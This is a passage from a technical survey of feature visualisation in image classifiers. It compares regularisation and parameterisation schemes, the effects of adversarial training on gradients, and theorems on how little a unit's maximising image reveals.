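The scheme also reveals a limit to the idea that a preconditioner leaves the objective alone. Suppose the program applies the Sobolev filter twice in each step, to the update and to the image. The resting point then satisfies

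∇s(x) = −(γ/η)(Id − γΔ)Δx

and the penalty on each wave is 1 + γω² times what it was. For a wave with γω² = 8 it is nine times as strong. Smoothing the update weakens the network's pull on fine waves but not the pull of the image filter, so the balance between them shifts. A filter on the update changes only the route when every force on the image passes through it. Many programs apply decay, clipping or blurring outside the optimiser, and there a change of preconditioner can change the answer.

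### What the comparisons found

Baust and colleagues tested the schemes on the "king crab" output of VGG19, with 160 steps of size 5 and filters of 11 × 11 pixels. The Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian, as expected from the formulas. Smoothing only the update produced images with fine detail but little large-scale structure. Smoothing the image, with or without the update, produced both fine detail and large-scale structure. Those images also contained people holding the crab, which reflects the photographs in ImageNet. A researcher looking for biases in the training data would have missed this one by smoothing only the update.

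In their reconstruction test, each network classified the other's reconstructions of 1,000 photographs. They reported numerical results for two of the schemes and for total variation.

| Regularisation | VGG19's reconstructions, classified correctly by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121's reconstructions, classified correctly by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Sobolev filter on the update | 43.5% | 4.5% |
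| Sobolev filter on the update and the image | 13.8% | 10.4% |

The first two rows are so close that the difference in the first column could easily be chance. Changing the search path thus worked about as well as adding an explicit penalty, at least with these step counts. The third row has the best result in one direction and by far the worst in the other, so no scheme was best for both networks. The researchers describe its reconstructions from DenseNet121 as the smoothest and most natural-looking. VGG19 also did best on these, though it still failed on nearly nine images in ten. In the reconstructions from VGG19, the same smoothing seems to have removed information that DenseNet121 needed.

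The framework explains what the filters do but leaves their values to the user. Baust and colleagues chose the filter sizes by hand and then set γ so that the filter just fitted its window. They also chose the step sizes by hand. These appear to control only the pace of the search, but the formula for the hidden penalty shows that they also control the smoothing. With the filter fixed at 9 × 9 pixels, cutting the step from 5 to 0.02 on DenseNet121 raises the hidden penalty 250-fold whenever the scheme smooths the image. The effect on the picture was certainly smaller than that, because the final stage lasted only eight steps, too few for the image to settle into the new balance.

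### An untrained network as the parameterisation

The parameterisation can do more than rescale waves. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) wrote the image as the output of a convolutional network with a fixed random input. The network's weights start out random rather than learned from photographs. The search adjusts these millions of weights, so it can reach almost any image.

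They tested which images the search finds easily by having it reproduce four targets: a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The search fitted the first two much faster than the others. They wrote that the parameterisation has "high impedance to noise and low impedance to signal". When the target was a photograph damaged by JPEG compression, the output had lost most of the blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps, but they had returned after 50,000 steps.

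So this prior acts only through the path the search takes, and its strength depends on when the user stops, as in the linear calculation. While the weights remain near their starting values, a step moves the image by about ηJJᵀ∇s, where J contains the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights. The architecture determines J, which has the same role here as the matrix A in the linear calculation.

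Later studies support this reading. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, showed that the network fits low frequencies first, so stopping early acts as a low-pass filter. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) analyses how the architecture determines the speed of fitting, and also finds that a natural image takes far fewer steps than noise. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, proved that as the layers become very wide, the images produced by random weights follow a stationary Gaussian process. Like the 1/k² model, this is a Gaussian model with the same statistics at every position, but its spectrum comes from the architecture. When they sampled from the resulting posterior instead of searching for the best fit, they no longer needed to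 stop early, as one would expect if early stopping had been substituting for a prior.

These studies concern the restoration of damaged photographs, where the target stays fixed. In activation maximisation, the network under study supplies a new gradient at every step and may keep pushing the image towards noise. Kattamis, Adel and Weller study a case somewhat closer to activation maximisation in *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*. They had the untrained network reproduce adversarial images and found that its early outputs were insensitive to the adversarial changes. But the perturbation was part of a fixed target and could not adapt to the parameterisation.

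Ulyanov and colleagues applied their method to activation maximisation, using the class outputs of two classifiers. Compared with total variation, it gave more natural and interpretable images for AlexNet, but the benefit was less clear for VGG-16. They judged both results by eye. They argue that an untrained prior avoids the bias of a trained generator, and it cannot add objects learned from training images. Its architecture still affects the results, however. Deeper networks filled large holes in photographs better, and connections that skip layers were "highly detrimental" for that task, although they had helped in other restoration work. Learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 also gave clearly different results. The method therefore requires choosing an architecture, a learning rate and a stopping time instead of the strength of a penalty, and only the architecture has much theory behind it.

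### A stack of resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained striking pictures with a much simpler parameterisation. They write the image as a sum of components at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, each enlarged to full size:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ enlarge(P_r))

The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components at once to increase the image's CLIP similarity to a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". It takes 100 plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.2. The full-size component can produce any image by itself, so the stack can produce every image that pixels can. Yet the search over the stack gave recognisable scenes, while the same search over pixels gave adversarial patterns.

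The power spectrum of a generated image fell as roughly 1/k², as in photographs. Fort and Whitaker take this as evidence that their parameterisation guides the search towards natural images, but they say that they lack a complete theory of why it works. The linear calculation supplies part of one. A component of r × r pixels can hold waves of up to about r/2 cycles. Each of its pixels covers (224/r)² pixels of the image and collects the gradient from all of them, so one step moves the waves it can hold about (224/r)² times as far as a step in pixels would. A wave of k cycles receives such a push from every component between r = 2k and r = 224:

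total push ≈ Σ (224/r)² ≈ 224² × (1/(2k) − 1/224)

The push falls roughly as 1/k for all but the finest waves. If the gradient is about equally strong at all frequencies, the magnitudes in the image also fall as 1/k and the power as 1/k². On this calculation, the natural spectrum comes from the even spacing of the resolutions. If the sizes had doubled each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), the push would fall as 1/k² and the power as 1/k⁴, and the image would be much smoother than a photograph.

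The calculation leaves out the tanh and treats the gradient as constant. It also does not explain why objects appear, since cloudy noise has the same spectrum. Fort and Whitaker found that neither the stack nor random changes to the image sufficed alone. At each step they averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, with shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They also found that combining three versions of CLIP helped slightly, and that some other versions made poor generators for no obvious reason. For many pictures they subtracted the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", weighted by 0.3 in some and 0.6 in others, to stop the search from writing the requested words into the image.

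### When the search fails

A setting that only steers the search can still determine whether the search finds anything. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, ran into this when applying Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3, a model that reads both text and images. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and searched for an image whose activations at that layer pointed in the same direction. They then gave GPT-5 a hint about the category and asked it what the image showed.

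At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. At layers 15 and 20 it recognised almost nothing. The researchers treat a recognisable image as proof that the layer represents the word and the picture in related ways. They draw no conclusion from an unrecognisable image, because the search may have failed, so their results are lower bounds. They add that their regularisation may sometimes be too restrictive and hide a real match.

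The settings give grounds for this caution. The researchers used two sets of values, depending on the layer, and describe the method as sensitive to them. The value that controls how strongly the search concentrates on the best-matching parts of the image was 0.005 for some layers and 0.5 for others. They kept the original method's maximum shift of 56 pixels but doubled the image width to 448 pixels, so the shift is half as large relative to the image. They also cite the original method for their noise level of 0.1, although Fort and Whitaker report 0.2.

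To help separate the effects of the search from those of the objective, Wybitul and colleagues ran a check that involved no synthesis. They measured how well the directions for "apple" and "orange" matched 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of pure noise. In the early and late layers, each direction matched photographs of its own fruit better than those of the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both matched the noise better than any of the photographs. Static therefore scores higher than real fruit on the objective in those layers, and a more efficient search would only reach it sooner. In a second model, InternVL 3, the directions matched the right photographs in the middle layers too, and the animals synthesised from those layers remained recognisable.

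## The view that the settings compensate for properties of the network

The contrast between InternVL 3 and Gemma 3 suggests that how hard a unit is to visualise depends partly on the network. On this view, feature visualisation needs tricks because of faults in the network. Either its layers put noise into the gradient, or it has learned to rely on patterns that people can't see. The remedy is then to improve the network rather than the regulariser.

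### Grids in the gradient

A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the width of the grid. During backpropagation, each output sends gradient back to every pixel its filter covered. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) points out that some pixels receive more gradient than their neighbours because more filter positions cover them.

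If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row of pixels with a stride of 2, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. If all its weights are 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the gradient is 2 at pixel 3, which two filter positions cover, and 1 at pixel 4, which only one covers.

| | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
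| Image shifted by one pixel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels get four times as much gradient as others. Making the filter width a multiple of the stride doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient also depends on the weights. A filter with weights 1, 2, 3 and 5 covers every pixel twice at a stride of 2, but the gradients still alternate between 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 5 = 7. At a stride of 1, every pixel's gradient includes all the weights, so the grid disappears.

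Odena and his co-authors saw the effect when they trained an image generator against a discriminator, the network that tells generated images from photographs. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradients. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer used a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution. They saw this difference only in some cases, when the generator itself was neither prone nor resistant to such patterns, but it shows that changing only the network that supplies the gradient can greatly weaken the pattern.

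The article also describes a less regular kind of noise, which it attributes to max pooling. A max pooling layer passes gradient back only to the position with the largest value in each neighbourhood. If the update increases that value, it remains the largest at the next step, and its neighbours again receive no gradient.

### What jitter cancels

The last row of the table is a derivation of jitter. For any filter weights and any stride s, averaging the gradient over s consecutive shifts gives every pixel the same gradient, equal to the sum of the weights divided by s. Random shifts build up this average over many steps.

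When the variables are pixels, Adam could remove the 1, 2 pattern without jitter, because it evens out step sizes. It can't remove a pattern that changes sign. A filter with weights 1, −3 and 1 gives gradients of 2 and −3, which Adam turns into equal steps in opposite directions. With jitter, the gradients average −0.5 everywhere over the two shifts.

The unaveraged gradient is accurate, since the unit in the example really does respond twice as strongly to the odd pixels. But which pixels get the stronger response depends on how the photograph lines up with the filters, and an object is as likely to begin on an even pixel as on an odd one. A researcher who wants to know what the unit detects regardless of alignment should therefore use the average. Unlike most justifications for a setting, this one doesn't depend on what the images look like.

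DeepDream, a 2015 program from Google that exaggerates whatever a network responds to in a picture, used jitter before this explanation existed. Odena and colleagues show that DeepDream leaves severe artefacts when the network stays in one position and milder ones when the position changes at every step. They credit Mike Tyka with noticing the connection. Some noise remains, as one would expect with max pooling. In a row with the values 4, 5 and 2 and pooling windows two pixels wide, 5 is the maximum whichever neighbour shares its window, so shifting the image doesn't spread the gradient evenly.

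### How far to shift the image

The strides of successive layers multiply, so the coarsest grid repeats at the total stride, which can be calculated from the architecture. The natural range for jitter is one full cycle, from 0 to one pixel less than the total stride.

GoogLeNet halves the width of its grid five times, from 224 to 7. Its total stride is 8 in the early mixed layers, 16 in the middle ones and 32 in the last ones. The first jitter in *Feature Visualization* is "up to 16 pixels". If that means 16 pixels in either direction, there are 33 possible shifts, one more than needed to cover the 32-pixel cycle of the last layers. If it means 0 to 16, the shifts cover the cycle of the middle layers but only half that of the last ones. So 16 pixels is close to the derived value for this network, although the article does not give this reason for choosing it. The derivation does not obviously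 explain the second jitter of 8 pixels.

It also implies that the range of shifts should depend on the network rather than the size of the image. Keeping the same maximum shift for a wider image, as Wybitul and colleagues did, therefore would not have made grids worse unless the program resized the image before the network received it.

However, grids can't be the whole problem. Fel and colleagues describe it as common knowledge that deeper models need more and larger transformations. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ in depth but have the same total stride of 32, so the derivation gives them the same jitter. A typical vision transformer has only one strided step, which cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide, so a 16-pixel jitter range should be enough to compensate for it. Yet Fel and colleagues report that the 2017 method fails on modern architectures however many transformations they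 apply, and their transformer images contained too much fine detail.

### Why scaling and rotation need another argument

No layer of a convolutional network has a grid of angles or sizes, so rotation and scaling have no cycle to average over. They work by replacing the objective s(x) with its average over the transformed images, E[s(T(x))].

Suppose one image produces an activation of 12 when upright but only 2 when rotated by a degree or more, while another produces 8 at every angle up to 5 degrees. The bare search ranks the first image higher. Averaging over the eleven whole-degree angles in the 2017 recipe gives the first image a score of (12 + 10 × 2)/11 ≈ 2.9 and the second a score of 8.

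For small angles t that average zero and have variance v, the average is approximately

s + (v/2) × d²s/dt²

with s and its second derivative measured at the upright image. At a sharp peak the second derivative is large and negative, so rotation acts as a penalty on images whose activation depends on an exact angle. Doubling the range of angles quadruples v and with it the penalty. The range therefore has the same role as λ in a regulariser, and the architecture can't supply it.

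A researcher could set the rotation range for each unit by rotating the unit's dataset photographs, recording how quickly its activation falls, and allowing only angles at which the activation stays high. This would give a wide range for a unit that detects fur and a narrow one for a unit that detects horizontal edges. The 2017 recipe uses 5 degrees for both.

Even jitter does more than cancel grids when the unit is a single neuron in a fixed position. A channel has neurons at every position, so shifting the image mostly shifts the channel's responses and barely changes their total. A single neuron responds to the same spot however the image shifts, so a 16-pixel jitter can act as a heavy blur. For example, if the neuron takes a weighted sum of the pixels, averaging its response over 33 consecutive shifts completely removes the effect of any horizontal or vertical wave that repeats every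 11 or 33 pixels.

### Training the network to ignore small changes

The other half of the view concerns what the network has learned. Standard training minimises a loss L, which measures the error on each photograph x with label y. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby image instead:

average over photographs of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each photograph, the program first takes a few gradient steps to find the change δ that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed photograph correctly. The training strength is ε, the limit on the size of δ.

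Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained the classifier ResNet-50 in this way on ImageNet and on a version of it with nine broad classes. They used ε = 3 and seven steps of size 0.5. A change of size 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, shifts each value by about two of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard for a person to notice.

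They then visualised neurons in the last layer before the class outputs, using 200 steps of gradient ascent from noise or from photographs. They used no regulariser, jitter or Fourier parameterisation. They limited the distance from the starting image to 1,000, but this had no effect because images with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 388 apart.

The robust network gave recognisable patterns. For a given neuron, the same pattern appeared from different starting images and in the test photographs that excited the neuron most. The standard ResNet-50 gave images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image. Engstrom and colleagues also found the robust network's images much clearer than regularised images from standard versions of GoogLeNet and VGG16. But those networks also differ from the robust one in architecture, and they judged the images by eye, so the comparison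 doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Engstrom and colleagues also found a similar contrast without visualising any unit. They altered one photograph to make its activations in that layer match those of another. With the standard network, the activations could match almost perfectly while the photograph looked much as it had before. With the robust network, the activations came close only after a large change to the photograph, which made it resemble the other one.

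*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared standard training with adversarial training using one or seven attack steps. The standard network's features looked like noise. Both kinds of adversarial training produced distinct patterns that persisted across random starts, though the patterns were slightly less complex after single-step training.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, applied plain ascent to class outputs and measured the results. They took 60 steps of size 1 on a robust ResNet-50. Two common scores disagreed about the images:

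| Measure on ImageNet | Robust classifier | BigGAN, a leading generator at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 |

The Inception Score is higher for images that another classifier labels confidently, while the Fréchet distance compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Santurkar and colleagues attribute their high Inception Score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. The score is therefore weak evidence of realism. Each run of their search also started from a random draw from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so the photographs had already supplied typical colours and a rough layout.

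### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on features. People don't notice small changes to an image, so a network that must also be insensitive to such changes is more likely to use the features that people use. An example with two patterns shows how this affects the gradient.

Suppose cats average +10 and dogs −10 along a coarse pattern, with a standard deviation of 5, and +1 and −1 along a fine pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two patterns are independent and Gaussian, the best classifier weights each by 2 × mean / variance, which is 0.8 for the coarse pattern and 50 for the fine one. Its gradient is about 60 times as strong along the fine pattern, so plain gradient ascent produces mostly the fine pattern. An attack with ε = 3 can move an average cat from +1 to −2 along the fine pattern, past the average dog, but only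 from +10 to +7 along the coarse one. A classifier trained against such attacks therefore has to stop using the fine pattern and rely on the coarse one.

High-frequency components vary least in photographs, which may partly explain why searches without the tuned settings produce high-frequency noise. On this account, the noise accurately represents something the classifier uses.

Another explanation is that standard training leaves much of the gradient undetermined. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function g(x) to every class score. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same, but the gradient of each raw score changes by ∇g(x). The paper says that robust classifiers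 resist such manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on the gradient. That can't be true of this change, which leaves the attacks unaffected as well. The arbitrariness of the raw scores' gradients is another reason to maximise the log-probability of a class instead.

*MAGIC* (2022) records two conjectures from earlier work: adversarial training makes the network learn higher-level features, or it keeps the gradients close to the surface on which natural images lie. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) turned the idea of a surface into a theorem in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. From any photograph, some directions run along the surface towards other plausible images, and the rest lead off it towards noise.

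Let f be one of the network's outputs, and add a small amount of Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ. The result follows in three steps:

1. For small noise the output changes by about ∇f·u, and the average of its square is σ²‖∇f‖².
2. If the program keeps only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the corresponding part of the gradient.
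3. The ratio of the two is ‖∇f_off‖²/‖∇f‖², which is the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface.

A network is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient points along the surface. This is almost a restatement, and it doesn't explain why training would produce such a network. To explain this, Srinivas and colleagues consider a training penalty on ‖∇f‖², which splits into a part along the surface and a part off it. Shrinking the part along the surface makes the network worse at telling real images apart. The penalty should therefore shrink the other part first, since doing so doesn't worsen performance on the training photographs.

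They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If the background is independent of both the class and the object, its probability is a common factor for all classes and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the gradients highlight only the object. In ImageNet, backgrounds often help to predict the class, so the gradients can highlight them too.

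To test the account, they trained small ResNet-18 networks with three kinds of robust training at many strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the surface. As the strength increased, sensitivity to noise off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and so did accuracy. They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model for the same class. The similarity rose with training strength up to an intermediate value and then declined.

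These results fit the theory, though Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. The theory is also incomplete for feature visualisation, because the theorem covers only tiny changes to a photograph, whereas activation maximisation often starts from noise and changes the image a lot. The argument about the ideal classifier applies only to class outputs, so it does not explain what a hidden neuron's gradient should look like.

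### Tests against human perception

If robust networks used the features that people use, their responses to unusual images should also match people's. Two recent studies tested this by searching the inputs of an image generator with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations and keeps the better ones. This method does not use gradients, so noisy gradients could not affect the outcome.

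In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept a unit's activation high while differing as much as possible from its preferred image. They measured the difference in pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer, and tested how well 25 people and several other networks could identify the right class from twelve. Images from a robust ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from a standard one, but this advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference in deeper layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. Robust training seems to align a network with human vision mainly at the level of pixels.

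In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, then asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices on its own images 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice about 86% of the time.

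The figure near 50% follows from the test's design. When two classifiers disagree, a person's choice agrees with exactly one of them, so the average across a pair must be 50%. The test does show that none of the four was closer to people than its rivals. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also cite an earlier study on small images, in which a pixel search that set robust networks against each other often produced pictures that people couldn't recognise. Robust training thus makes readable images more likely under plain ascent but doesn't guarantee them for every objective.

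### The cost of changing the network

Images of one classifier do little to explain a different one that is already in use. Adversarial training changes more than a network's gradient. It also changed the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet networks.

| ResNet-50 | Correct on photographs | Correct on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Adversarially trained | 57.90% | 35.16% |

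Robust training also changes a network's internal features. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine robust networks of various architectures had representations similar to one another but different from those of standard networks and from those in macaque visual cortex. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that robust training largely suppresses the edge and colour detail found in the first layer of a standard network. A neuron in a standard network may therefore have no counterpart in a robust one.

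A developer could avoid the mismatch by deploying the robust network itself. *MAGIC* uses a weakly trained, "quasi-robust" classifier that keeps high accuracy, and finds that the classifier's gradients become more structured as ε increases. But changing the network only helps people who control its training, and it isn't the only way to get clearer images. Görgün and colleagues obtained them from standard networks by matching the statistics of real images.

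Adversarial training also has its own settings, including ε. Santurkar and colleagues took a common value of ε = 0.5 for 32 × 32 images and scaled it up roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. This gives 3.5 for 224 × 224 images, but they used 3, 3.5 or 5 depending on the dataset. They had too little computing power to compare values systematically. They report that doubling ε on the small images made almost no difference, and suggest that it might be better to choose ε by targeting a particular accuracy under attack.

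How ‖δ‖ is measured also matters. With a limit on the largest change to any one pixel instead of on the overall size of the change, a classifier of horses and zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the search no longer turned zebras into plausible horses.

Still, ε has an advantage over most of the settings in the 2017 recipe, because the developer fixes it once, before visualising anything, and it then applies to every unit. The experiments of Srinivas and colleagues also suggest that ε could be chosen without looking at pictures, by increasing it until sensitivity along the surface of natural images begins to fall. They advise against exceeding the robustness of the ideal classifier, but nobody can measure that directly.

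Choosing a better ε does not solve the problem of the discarded patterns. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes nonrobust features as features that help to predict the class but can be turned into evidence for another class by a small adversarial change. On their own, they look like noise to people. If a standard classifier of medical scans relies on them, the static in its visualisations reflects part of how it reaches a diagnosis, and readable images from a robust replacement would omit that part.

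The static is hard to interpret because so many different images can excite the same output. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes measuring how many dimensions there are in the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. The more dimensions there are, the more ways a search can raise the class score without producing a recognisable image. One image of static therefore shows that the network assigns such patterns to the class, but not which of them affect its decisions on real photographs.

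## The view that no setting can make the maximum informative

Activation maximisation finds the highest point of a function, which reveals little about the rest of it. Even a readable picture can therefore reveal as little as static about how a network treats real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved theorems based on this observation in *Don't trust your eyes*. If the theorems apply in practice, better settings can't make the method informative, because even a perfect search would return too little information.

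### What a user can predict from the extremes

Researchers often claim that feature visualisation shows what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues make this claim precise by asking whether a user could predict the unit's activation on a new image. Let f(x) be the activation on image x, with activations and pixel values both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search, so the user receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. A decoder is any rule that uses these images and activations to predict the activation on every other image. Its error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation over all images.

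One decoder requires no insight at all. It always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. Every activation lies between the two extremes, so

error ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This is Proposition 1. According to Theorem 1, no decoder comes with a better guarantee for several broad classes of function, including neural networks. For any decoder and any unit in such a class, the class contains a unit with the same extremes for which

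error ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether the activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Again, unless the unit is constant, the class contains a unit with the same extremes for which the decoder gets at least one image wrong.

The proof needs only two functions. Suppose that an image consists of a single pixel with brightness x, and compare two units:

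| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness x reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line. The second unit's activation starts rising at x = 0 and levels off at x = 0.5. Both have a lowest activation of 0 at x = 0 and a highest of 1 at x = 1, so the user sees the same visualisation for both and has to make the same prediction. At x = 0.5 the true activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

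The second unit also reaches its maximum at every brightness above one half, so a search could return a different image for it. Giving the flat stretches a slight slope removes these ties. If the first unit has an activation of 0.01 at the midpoint and the second has 0.99, each extreme is unique and the error is still at least 0.49.

### Which assumptions would help

Knowing more about the unit could narrow down the possibilities, but Geirhos and colleagues examined a list of assumptions and found very few strong enough to do so.

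| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat facets) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (never falls, or never rises, as pixels brighten) | No | No |
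| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several pixels | No | No |
| It is affine, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps a little, since it may reduce the guaranteed error from a half to a quarter of the range. The limit L matters more, because adversarial training tends to lower it. L is the most that the activation can change per unit of change in the pixel that changes most. The impossibility proof applies whenever L times the distance between the two extreme images is at least twice the range of activations. That distance is at most 1, so if L is below 2, the proof does not apply to a unit that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Moving such a unit's activation from its minimum to its maximum would require changing some pixel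 by more than half the full brightness range. With a larger L, the proof fails to apply only if the unit's two extreme images are close enough together. At L = 10, for example, every pixel would have to differ between them by less than a fifth of the brightness range. The robust ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues examined was trained against changes of 4 brightness levels out of 255, which is less than 2%.

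The result for affine units looks surprising because these are the simplest units. Take two units that each see two pixels, f = x₁ and f = 1 − x₂. Both equal 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and both equal 0 when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. In general, an affine unit's activation is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is white and every pixel with a negative weight is black, so the image that maximises it shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

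For the simplest units, however, a regulariser can make the maximum informative. With the squared-pixel penalty, the best image for a linear unit with weights w is w/(2λ), provided the penalty is strong enough to keep this image within the allowed pixel range. A user who knows λ can then calculate every weight from the image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that regularisation could make prediction reliable for affine units.

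### Worst cases and trained networks

Both theorems concern the worst image for the worst unit in a class. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that they could prove the same results for average error, with different constants. That doesn't follow for functions in general, because two functions can differ greatly on one image and hardly at all on the others. But for the broadest classes, a more extreme pair of units leads to the same conclusion. One unit is silent except on images very close to the maximum, and the other is fully active except on images very close to the minimum. The two have the same maximum and minimum but differ by almost the full range on nearly every image, so any decoder has an average error of about half the range on at least one of them.

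A more serious objection is that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The table includes networks trained to minimise their average error, but this class allows any training data. The proof uses uniformly random inputs and random labels, with label probabilities chosen so that the desired function has the lowest possible average error, and nobody trains an image classifier on such data. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so ordinary training could learn them, but they leave open how often it does.

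The argument also applies beyond feature visualisation. Without assumptions, a finite set of observations doesn't constrain a function's values anywhere else. By this standard, a classifier's accuracy on 50,000 test photographs would give no information about the next photograph. People rely on test accuracy because they assume that the next photograph will come from the same source. The theorems therefore show that a visualisation needs assumptions to be informative, but not that the assumptions people make about trained networks are false.

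In experiments, people have used visualisations to predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that success on some units must come with failure on others. But the theorems establish only that those other units exist in the class, and training may never produce them.

The theory suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this. They used 84 units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) for which two of them and another colleague had already measured how well people understood the visualisations. For each unit, they ran the search from 20 photographs and recorded how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. When they instead measured how far the whole search strayed from a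 straight line, the correlation was 0.02. They treat the result as preliminary, and the choice of how many steps to count may have helped to produce it.

Users also have dataset examples, but researchers usually show the ones with the highest activations, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks yet behave very differently nearby. Randomly chosen photographs are more useful. With 1,000 of them, a user can estimate what share of all photographs activates the unit above its midpoint, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the function. This is compatible with the theorems because the estimate concerns photographs as a group, not each possible image. Activation maximisation can't provide such an estimate under any settings because it keeps only the peak.

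### Regularised maxima and sampled images

The theorems are about the true maximum, whereas nearly everyone uses a regularised one. The difference turns out to be small for black-box units. If x* maximises s(x) − λR(x), then every other image satisfies

s(x) ≤ s(x*) + λ(R(x) − R(x*))

The visualisation thus sets a ceiling on the activation of every image. Suppose that x* has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 2, and that λ is 0.5. A photograph with a penalty of 6 can have an activation of at most 12, and a smoother one with a penalty of 1 can reach at most 9.5. Either activation could also be zero. A user who knows nothing else about the unit still can't predict its activations below the ceiling, where almost all photographs lie.

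Other settings make even the ceiling on activation less informative. MACO compares only images with one fixed magnitude spectrum, so its ceiling applies only to images with exactly that spectrum, which hardly any photograph has. With random transformations, the ceiling applies to the average activation over transformed copies of an image. If the search stops at a local peak, it doesn't establish a ceiling.

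A complete distribution over images, such as q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z from the distributional view, is different. Rearranging the formula gives

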